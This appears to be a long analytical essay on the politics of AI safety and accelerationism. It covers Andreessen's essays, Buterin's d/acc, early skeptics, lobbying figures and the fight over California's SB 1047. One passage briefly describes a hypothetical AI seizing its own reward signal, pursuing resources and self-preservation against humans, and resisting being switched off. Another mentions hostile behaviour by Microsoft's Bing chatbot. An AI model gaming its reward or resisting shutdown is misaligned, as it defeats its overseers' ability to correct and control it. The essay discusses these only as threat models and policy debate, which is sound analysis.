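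In the optimistic half of the essay, Andreessen argues that smarter people do better at almost everything, that human intelligence built the modern world, and that AI will give everybody more intelligence to work with, including a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist. He then rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or make inequality much worse. On jobs, he argues that automation lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. He accepts a fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it.

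He calls the idea that AI could cause extinction a "category error". He argues that AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody. He also calls the fear unscientific and asks what would falsify it. This second argument is better, because people who want costly rules should be able to name an observation that would change their minds, and nobody can test for extinction in advance.

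The first point does not rebut the argument that advocates actually make. The program Holden Karnofsky describes could seize control of its own reward signal without being alive or hating anyone. Buterin gives the more general argument, known as instrumental convergence, that acquiring resources and staying safe are useful steps toward a very wide range of goals, and that humans might get in the way of both. Researchers can test parts of this by checking whether a trained system games its reward or resists being switched off. Andreessen's own forecast of abundance is no easier to falsify. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when discussing its dangers.

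Andreessen also targets the most extreme positions. He describes his opponents as wanting anything from a ban on AI to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war, and links to Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME. The pause letter, by contrast, asked for a six-month pause. His argument about enforcement is stronger. He argues that AI is information, and that stopping its spread would require a world government that watched every computer. The usual reply is that training the most powerful models takes large clusters of specialized chips, which governments could track without monitoring personal computers. That works for new frontier models, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

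In his final argument, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all and proposes that the United States and its allies develop AI as fast as they can. He also wants "no regulatory barriers" to open-source AI, which Chinese developers could then use as freely as anyone. Somebody who thinks Chinese access to advanced AI is the greatest danger has a reason to restrict open models, and Andreessen never addresses this in the essay. He might answer that wide use of American models, including inside China, is how the West would win.

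### Baptists and bootleggers

The most influential part of the essay borrows an old idea from economics. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licensing and similar rules protected them from startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

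The argument is good because it works even if the Baptists are honest and correct. A real danger can still lead to a bad law if the companies that understand the technology best also write the details. Large firms can afford compliance departments that small ones cannot. Culpepper found that politicians defer to companies' expertise when voters are not watching, which gives some independent reason to worry about this. Scott Alexander had openly accepted such a bargain in 2022.

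Andreessen's main example is weaker than the theory. He writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger. But banks can grow for many reasons, and he does not compare their growth with what would have happened without the law.

Andreessen also defines "bootlegger" so broadly that the term covers nearly everyone. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and he includes links to universities and think tanks. Jacobs followed one of the links and found a Stanford project that had reported benefits as well as risks. By Andreessen's standard, nobody whose job is to study a danger can be believed about it, and neither can an investor in dozens of AI companies, like Andreessen himself. Jacobs points out that Andreessen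 never examines his own motives. Opponents of AI rules also include both sincere believers and people who stand to profit.

*AI is Oil, Not God*, an accelerationist essay in the investor's newsletter Not Boring, calls signing a letter in support of open models "a selfish act" that also happens to serve consumers. That seems sensible. But if self-interest does not discredit that letter, it does not discredit a laboratory that asks for regulation either, and one has to read the laboratory's proposal to judge it.

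The Baptists-and-bootleggers argument is therefore most useful as a warning about how to write rules. Legislators can exempt small developers, avoid licenses that incumbents help to grant, and check who lobbies for which clause. Andreessen admits that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives and promises to consider their arguments on the merits, but a few paragraphs later he calls AI risk a millenarian cult.

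### The manifesto and the price of delay

On October 16, 2023, Andreessen published a second and more sweeping essay, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, made up of about 108 short declarations in 15 parts, many of them beginning "We believe". By then he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, and 404 Media noticed that the essay links to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described the manifesto as a bolder attack on regulating technology than Silicon Valley had produced in years. It also reported that Andreessen was due eight days later at a forum on AI held by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

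Most of the manifesto is about technology and markets in general. Its main claim about AI is that slowing it down will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune replied by asking whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. That only partly answers the claim, because the pause letter did not cover existing medical software but did target general models, which may prove useful for medical research.

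Buterin takes the harm of delay more seriously than most people who worry about AI. He thinks regulators are often far too slow to approve drugs and vaccines, and that losing even a decade of technological progress is very harmful. He points to a chart of life expectancy in which the gains of the past century are much larger than the losses from both world wars.

Rough arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number on average. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent. If the true figure were 7.5 percent, a year's delay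 would save as many lives as it lost by removing a tenth of the risk.

A pause can easily meet that bar if the year goes into useful safety work, and more easily still if future generations count. It cannot meet it if the risk is close to zero, as most accelerationists believe. By the same calculation, Andreessen's objection is fair when applied to badly designed pauses, because a pause during which nobody learns anything leads to deaths without any benefit. Calling this murder adds little, because if preventing a benefit is murder, then releasing a system with a small chance of killing everyone must be at least as bad.

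### Buterin's alternative

Buterin published his essay in November 2023, six weeks after the manifesto, and called his position "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He agrees with e/acc that technology has done enormous good and that handing control to a small group is dangerous, but he disagrees that AI is just another technology. He argues that the printing press and the airplane changed who had power over whom, whereas AI is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, so its rise may be more like humans surpassing monkeys.

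He proposes to speed up the technologies that make people harder to attack. A mountainous country such as Switzerland can have a gentle, decentralized government because it is hard to invade, and he wants inventions that give everyone similar protection. His examples include air filtering and rapid vaccines against pandemics, better computer security, and tools that help people spot false claims without giving anyone the power to censor. One of the organizations he describes has already funded work on air quality and vaccines with money from an accidental cryptocurrency windfall.

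Andreessen also wants governments to use AI for defense, so he and Buterin agree on a good deal. They disagree about whether the market will pick the right technologies by itself. Buterin doubts that "maximize profit" will do so, and he took the idea of choosing among technologies from effective altruist writing, where it is called differential technology development. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for comments on his essay, and readers in both camps found it reasonable.

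D/acc is a persuasive reply to the argument for markets because it offers a way to reduce some dangers without a central authority. It is less reassuring about the danger that safety advocates fear most. Buterin admits that the line between offensive and defensive technology is blurry, and an air filter can't protect people from a machine that outthinks its owners. He seems to have recognized this problem. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he later proposed legal liability for the developers, deployers and users of AI, along with a global "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Although Buterin shares e/acc's fear of central power, this proposal would go much further than the pause letter.

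### How the enemies changed

Read in order, the founding texts show a change in how accelerationists wrote about safety advocates and regulation.

| Text | Safety advocates | Slowing AI down | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, July 2022 | "AGI alarmists" and "anti-AGI factions of EA"; names no individual advocate | Opposes "deceleration" in general; does not mention a pause | Two passing mentions, both as examples of top-down control |
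| *Why AI Will Save the World*, June 2023 | A "cult" that includes paid "doomers"; links to Yudkowsky's article and names a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried | Attacks bans and airstrikes; links to press coverage of the pause letter | About ten mentions, and a closing plan that opposes any barrier to open-source AI |
| *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, October 2023 | Lists "existential risk" among many hostile ideas, beside sustainability and tech ethics | Calls deaths from slower AI "a form of murder" | Attacks the precautionary principle; has no legislative plan |

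Accelerationist writing about regulation became more specific between 2022 and June 2023, though regulation did not come up more often relative to length. Jezos and Bayeslord mention it twice in about 1,200 words in 2022, and Andreessen mentions it about ten times in 7,000 words in June 2023. Jezos and Bayeslord treat regulation as one example of a general mistake about complex systems, and the alarmists as people with the wrong philosophy. Andreessen writes about particular people with particular demands and sets out a plan for what governments should do instead.

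In October, Andreessen attacks a still wider range of ideas. He insists that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and these ideas include much of what corporate critics had asked for over several decades. AI safety advocacy is only a small part of what he opposes. Lonsdale, a technology investor who interviewed Verdon, similarly describes e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", and the campaign against economic growth is much older than the campaign against AI risk.

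Andreessen attributed his June essay to the spring's alarm, which fits the provocation account fairly well. His explanation fits the proposal account about equally well, because he complained about "hysteria" and demands for laws together. He gave this explanation to an interviewer while promoting the essay, and his investments would have given him reasons to oppose AI regulation whatever prompted the essay.

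A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the texts have different authors. Two pseudonymous posters jotting down a philosophy and an investor addressing Washington would probably have written differently even in the same month. The texts are good evidence of what each author wanted readers to believe and whom he chose as an opponent, but they are poor evidence of why a movement grew and don't show how many people belonged to it. Counting followers would not help much, since people also follow accounts to argue with them or laugh at them, and putting "e/acc" in a profile takes no effort. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who mocked such labels as "pronouns for tech people".

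### What became of the label

People kept using the label "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) after its first burst of publicity. The technology entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked it when he welcomed Donald Trump's 2024 election victory. In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* still treated e/acc as an active movement with Verdon as a leader. In 2026, RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* described it as having gained ground among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right.

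That last phrase suggests that the movement's politics shifted. Early on, an informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right, and Jezos maintained that the old culture war was over. The poll is weak evidence, but by 2026 at least one observer placed e/acc on one side of that war.

Critics and reviewers may keep using a name after the people who adopted it have lost interest, so these mentions do not establish that anyone still organizes under it. Andreessen's firm, however, has kept the arguments in circulation. On January 1, 2026, it reissued an October 2023 podcast (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* and filed it under "Perennial". In a later interview, a16z's *American Dynamism*, Andreessen blames regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure for holding AI back. The firm's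 summary of the interview covers export controls, data centers and energy, but not the accelerationist claims about the will of the universe.

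## The order of events since 2014

AI risk had an earlier burst of publicity in 2014 and 2015, when companies earned far less money from AI than they do now and legislators had proposed almost nothing to address its dangers. The publicity began with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much smarter than people could cause a catastrophe if their designers made mistakes. Reviewing the book, Brundage (2015) noted that earlier discussion had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

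The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk soon warned that AI might doom humanity, and Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon". IBTimes UK also mentions two open letters from 2015, one about keeping AI under human control and one calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Opponents therefore had public warnings to react to while many safety advocates avoided the press.

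### Replies to the first warnings

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in February 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively yet. As evidence, he said that translation programs had read more English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, but still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different methods.

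Ng disagreed but did not try to stop anyone. A year later he said he didn't object to committees that studied the danger but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). By March 2017 he was complaining more sharply that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). AI-ethics critics later said something similar about the pause letter.

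The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was more organized. It gave an annual Luddite Award to the ideas and policies it considered most hostile to technology. The ten nominees that ITIF (2015) announced in December included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, supporters of a ban on killer robots, states that limited license plate readers, and activists against genetically modified food. The "alarmists" won with 27 percent of a public vote, according to ITIF (2016). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, granted that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and the public and would erode support for research. He also said "we should be accelerating AI development", more than six years before e/acc had a name.

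In June, ITIF (2016) followed the award with a report on five "myths" about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and cause human extinction. Atkinson repeated the argument in the Huffington Post just before a White House discussion of AI that July, and ITIF cited the report in testimony to a California state commission in January 2018.

ITIF's work is the closest thing to counter-mobilization in these years, because ITIF was a permanent organization trying to influence officials. It also gives the provocation account some support, since Atkinson objected to the warnings themselves. But ITIF was defending technology against many critics, and it would have given its award that year with or without the AI warnings. Safety advocates had also made few demands for it to oppose.

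In July 2017 Musk told American governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for swift regulation. When a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about this during a live Facebook broadcast, he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017). Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". It is hard to tell whether Zuckerberg objected more to Musk's warning or to his call for regulation.

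### Baum's forecast

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked whether this kind of skepticism would turn into a campaign. He defined politicized skepticism as public doubt meant to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled in order to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel interests and ideological opponents of regulation later did the same with global warming.

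In 2018 Baum found only hints of this in AI. Skeptics were "not running ad campaigns or other major dollar operations", and they mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. He suspected some academics of playing down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and thought corporate leaders such as Zuckerberg might be trying to avoid regulation. But a survey he cited found that only two of 45 projects working toward human-level general AI were dismissive of the risks.

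He expected industry to become much more motivated if advanced AI proved profitable and regulation threatened the profits. He also thought that doubt would work unusually well in this case:

- Many of the experts best placed to settle the dispute build the technology, so they and their employers have a reason to avoid restrictions.
- Mainstream computer scientists were already skeptical, so companies would not need to pay anyone to be.
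- Superintelligence does not exist yet, and if it could be catastrophic, some ways of testing its safety are too dangerous to try.
- Several of the companies run the platforms and search engines through which people get information.

Baum acknowledged that companies might instead express concern, to look responsible and so avoid regulation. Critics later accused OpenAI and others of doing much the same.

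Baum wrote this early version of the postponement account four years before ChatGPT, so he did not have the benefit of hindsight. He was less accurate about what opponents would say. Some did dismiss the danger as unscientific, but they argued at least as much about China, startups and the benefits of faster progress. His forecast of opposition was also fairly safe, because most industries resist rules that threaten their profits. Baum gave publicity a smaller role, writing that the attention of the mid-2010s had prompted more outspoken skepticism. This suggests that warnings lead people to argue against them, but that opponents start spending money when profits are threatened.

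### Events from 2022 to 2025

The last column of this table omits essays and posts, which anyone can publish without money or an organization.

| Period | Publicity by safety advocates | Binding proposals | Opponents' steps that took money or organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Little on a large scale; OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November | The EU negotiates its AI Act | None known against safety advocates; e/acc begins online |
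| January to June 2023 | Yudkowsky's TIME article and the pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) | Senators discuss a national regulator, but no bill is close to passing | Companies begin hiring many more AI lobbyists, for many purposes |
| July to December 2023 | No letter as prominent as the spring's | Biden's executive order (October); EU negotiators agree on the AI Act (December) | AI lobbying continues; e/acc supporters hold parties and sell merchandise |
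| 2024 | MIRI explains its turn to policy and communications | California's SB 1047 (introduced in February, vetoed in September) | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 |
| January to June 2025 | Continued outreach and protests | New York's legislature passes a safety bill, the RAISE Act (June) | Lobbying over a federal ban on state AI laws |
| July to December 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence (October) | The Senate rejects the ban on state laws (July); California enacts SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 (September) | Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million (August); companies form the AI Infrastructure Coalition (November) |

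Publicity was most prominent in the spring of 2023, but the large campaigns against particular safety rules came later. Lobbying started to grow earlier, in 2023, before Congress had a serious safety bill to vote on.

### What the lobbying figures measure

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted the federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers at least once in a year. Their report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors AI regulation, gives these totals:

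| Year | Lobbyists working on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number rose by 66 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) used a narrower measure and reported that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023.

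Few of these lobbyists were hired to fight safety advocates. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than any other client, but hospitals, retailers and drug companies also hired dozens. Software and services companies accounted for only 30 percent of corporate clients' lobbying. Some of the growth may also come from existing technology lobbyists changing their label. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

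Some of the money came from known opponents of safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz had 42 AI lobbyists in 2025, nearly as many as Google. The firm also belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition, along with Meta, Microsoft and ExxonMobil. That coalition focuses mainly on data centers and energy, so even membership in it is not clear evidence of opposition to AI safety.

### Whether publicity enlarged e/acc

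E/acc predates the public turn, but the public turn could still have made the movement much larger. Finding out would require regular counts of its supporters starting before ChatGPT, and no sound study seems to include them.

The evidence of the movement's growth is anecdotal. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that the audience for the founders' live audio discussions had grown from fewer than ten people to as many as 10,000. Verdon's "Beff Jezos" account had about 50,000 followers that month. Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described hundreds of people at an accelerationist party in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023. The movement had clearly grown, but ChatGPT, the pause letter and Marc Andreessen's endorsement all came in the same period, so the cause is hard to isolate. Follower counts, audience figures and internet searches also include critics.

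The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 may also have brought people to e/acc. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday, and the next day Andreessen posted "E/acc!", according to Fortune (2023). Many people saw the dispute as a fight between accelerationists and "doomers". Two of the board members who had tried to remove Altman supported effective altruism, according to The Free Press, but they had acted in private. If the crisis did bring people to e/acc, it fits Richard Ngo's argument about the pursuit of power better than an argument about publicity.

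Network studies do not establish how large e/acc was. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examined the debate around the pause letter but did not measure the movement's size. Automated sentiment analysis missed a change in the discussion that the researchers could see for themselves, so they coded by keyword instead. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) identified 349 pro-AI and 588 anti-AI activist accounts, but on a different platform and years later. It also found that interest in AI topics came in short bursts, so a count made during one burst could mislead.

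*Quantifying the structure of controversial discussions with unsupervised methods* (Kolic, Aguirre-López and colleagues, 2022) suggests a better measure. It used retweets to separate believers from skeptics in Twitter's climate discussion during 2019. The number of skeptics rose significantly around the main school strikes that September, although polarization fell. A similar rise in accelerationists after the pause letter would have been decent evidence that publicity enlarged the movement, but only if it lasted, because such effects can fade. *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017) followed four disputes for five years and found that controversy increased when attention spiked, with no sign of a long-term rise in polarization.

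Growth in e/acc would not necessarily mean more organized opposition to AI safety advocacy. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion and an e/acc supporter, told The Free Press that the movement's "first physical manifestation" was GrowSF. That group campaigns for more housing, better schools and a well-funded police department in San Francisco.

### ChatGPT as a common cause

ChatGPT raised investors' hopes, enlarged the advocates' audience and increased legislators' interest in regulation at the same time, which makes any comparison between the periods before and after 2023 difficult. If the opposition organized only because of the new market, and would have done so without the pause letter, lobbying would still have risen in 2023, around the time of the letter. The yearly totals could look the same if the letter had been the whole cause.

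AI products also frightened people without help from advocates. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from the start of the public turn, describes the alarm that followed hostile behavior by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had been skeptical of the dangers, became more worried because OpenAI and Microsoft were releasing systems so quickly. The post welcomes such scares as opportunities to persuade the public, but warns that clumsy advocacy could polarize people as the climate debate had. Some of the apparent effect of advocates' publicity may therefore be a reaction to the products.

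Lobbyists point to ChatGPT as a cause of the boom. Joel Richard of the lobbying firm Invariant told Bloomberg Government that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks". According to Tanglis and O'Grady, the number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, much faster than the number for AI issues overall. At least that part of the boom probably reflects the market, because an open letter about extinction gives a power company little reason to lobby about data centers.

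Warnings about AI drew publicity from 2014 to 2017, before ChatGPT and the market it created. Hawking and Musk were more famous than almost anyone who signed the later letters, yet the response was mostly ridicule, an award and some policy papers. This is some evidence that warnings alone don't produce expensive opposition, but the comparison is weak because the earlier campaign was smaller and asked for much less.

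### Publicity, bills and spending

AI lobbying grew rapidly in 2023 even though no AI legislation was moving, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. This growth is the best evidence that spending follows publicity, but companies also lobby to influence bills that have not been written yet, and senators were already discussing a national regulator. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 as lawmakers looked more closely at regulation. It spent $380,000 that year and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. The lobbying may also be part of the reason no bills were moving, since lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the campaign had succeeded.

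Later spending follows legislation more closely. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) attributes the lobbying boom to debates about regulation and reports record AI lobbying income in the last quarter of 2025. A dominant subject that year was whether federal law should override state AI rules. Leading the Future launched 29 months after the pause letter, but about eight weeks after the Senate refused to block state laws and ten weeks after New York's legislature passed its safety bill.

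The election calendar explains some of that timing, because political committees often start raising money the year before a vote. Even so, the campaigns against safety rules follow bills more closely than they follow publicity. The general rise in AI lobbying does not clearly follow either, and ChatGPT is the most likely reason it began.

Publicity may still be partly to blame, because it helps bills get written. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 less than a year after the center published the extinction statement. If the statement made the bill possible and the bill drew opposition from companies, then publicity contributed to that opposition after a delay. Advocates could have avoided this only by giving up the bill as well, or by finding a way to pass it quietly.

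## Lobbying on state safety bills

California's SB 1047 drew the first large campaign against an AI safety bill. Companies, investors, researchers and members of Congress argued over it in public letters for much of 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, kept amending it during the debate, so some objections that were accurate about the June text no longer applied to the version that reached the governor in September.

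### What SB 1047 required

Wiener aimed the bill at models larger than any then on the market. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts, but only the legislature could lower the dollar amounts.

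The developer of a covered model had to:

- protect it from theft and misuse, and be able to shut down its training and every copy under the developer's control
- write, follow and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
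- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees take safety concerns to the state without retaliation.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Other grave harms" of similar severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

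If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were. Nobody needed a license or the state's permission to train or release a model.

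### Supporters, opponents and amendments

Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it. Elon Musk also endorsed it, CalMatters (2024) reported, although he owned an AI company that might have had to comply.

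Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and most technology trade groups opposed the bill. Google wrote that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Academics and researchers also opposed it, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Eight California Democrats in the US House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with their concerns, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed the bill.

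Some opponents disliked the people behind the bill. When someone posted a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). Wiener complained that opponents kept calling supporters "doomers", and insisted that the bill was about bioweapons and cyberattacks rather than "Terminator" scenarios. The Assembly committee's analysis weakened his case by twice quoting a warning about human extinction.

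The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before most of the public campaign. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, one of the opposing groups, said critics had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public because they were unhappy with the changes they got.

Wiener amended the bill in two main rounds, in June and August. The table compares the text opponents attacked in the summer with the text that passed.

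| Provision | Earlier text (June and July 2024) | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | The same count, and a cost above $10 million |
| Shutdown | Any covered model, plus altered copies under the developer's control | Only models and copies under the developer's control |
| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
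| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Main civil penalties | For any violation | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new board |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes were concessions to industry, though the start date for audits moved two years closer.

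In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* summarized these as fewer penalties before any harm occurred, no Frontier Model Division, no requirement that cloud companies check their customers, and no perjury provision. Wiener accepted most of them but kept the customer checks. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. This was weaker than an endorsement, but no other leading laboratory went as far in supporting the bill.

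OpenAI (2024) sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day. After the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of other groups also remained opposed, telling legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Meta restated its opposition after the bill passed.

Unlike the other companies, Anthropic softened its position after amendments removed most of the terms it had objected to, which is consistent with opposing the particular proposal rather than regulation in general. The Chamber of Commerce behaved more like an opponent of any binding state rule. The other companies' motives are harder to judge, because the final bill still contained audits, penalties and a bar on risky releases, and a company could dislike those without objecting to all regulation.

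Anthropic thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated" the damage from burdensome or illogical rules until very late. Anthropic was negotiating when it wrote this, so it had a reason to present its own amendments as the solution. Still, companies that want regulation rarely say that drafting mistakes increased the opposition to it, and the objections below illustrate what Anthropic meant.

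### Startups

The investors' case centered on startups. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, a16z (2024) argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI startups had already raised more than that. But the bill would have covered a company only if it spent that much on computing power for a single model, regardless of how much it had raised.

More seriously, the same letter applied the wrong threshold to existing models. It counted at least three above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would soon triple, but that threshold applied only to people who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. The three models, made by Google, Meta and OpenAI, were new models, for which the threshold was 10^26. No public model had reached that level, according to Wiener (2024), who had written to a16z and Y Combinator a month earlier.

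The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was false even of the earlier text, which placed duties only on a "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or fine-tuned it beyond the threshold. A startup that adapted somebody else's model for customer service, for example, would have had no duties under the bill.

a16z was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's two main thresholds imply. Then 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which is out of reach for most startups. But computing gets cheaper, and after a few years ordinary companies might have crossed the line without anyone deciding that they should. The $10 million minimum in the final text fixed this.

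The amendments also left startups exposed to an indirect risk. A startup that built its product on a covered model would lose the product if a court ordered the developer to shut the model down. That seems unlikely to have happened often, but the objection is fair and doesn't depend on misreading the definitions.

### Open-weight models

Y Combinator warned that the shutdown rule could become a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers, so a rule requiring it to do so would have made publishing a large model illegal.

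Wiener replied in July that the rule had never been meant to cover models outside the developer's control, and that an amendment had made this "crystal clear". But the amended definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" separately from altered copies "controlled by a developer", so the limit applied only to the copies. a16z noticed this and was right about the wording, even if nobody in Sacramento wanted that result. Its objection was still valid in early August, but the final text resolved it by the end of the month by adding the missing words.

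A second objection, that the bill would discourage developers from publishing model weights, remained after the amendments. The bill would have required a developer to consider, before release, what other people might do to the model afterward, including removing its safeguards, and would have barred release if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor customers' use of the model or cut them off, as it could if it kept the weights private, so it would have needed much more confidence before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and her colleague Anna Eshoo raised this objection after the August amendments, predicting that the bill would push developers toward keeping their most capable models closed (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

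They were probably right about that incentive, though it would have affected only the few developers who spend over $100 million on a model and then give it away, which in 2024 chiefly meant Meta. Whether the incentive was a flaw depends on how dangerous such models might become. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, a safety law that treated open and closed release identically would miss the main difference between them. For people who think models that dangerous are a long way off, the bill burdened a useful practice for little benefit.

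### Perjury and prison

More than 130 startup founders signed a Y Combinator letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

This was false. The earlier text required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms the model might cause and how far the company's precautions might fall short. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an officer who honestly but mistakenly believed a model was safe would have committed no crime. Even a16z, in its August letter, described knowledge of the facts as part of the offense under California law. Lovely called the founders' claim "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*, a critical review of the opponents' campaign.

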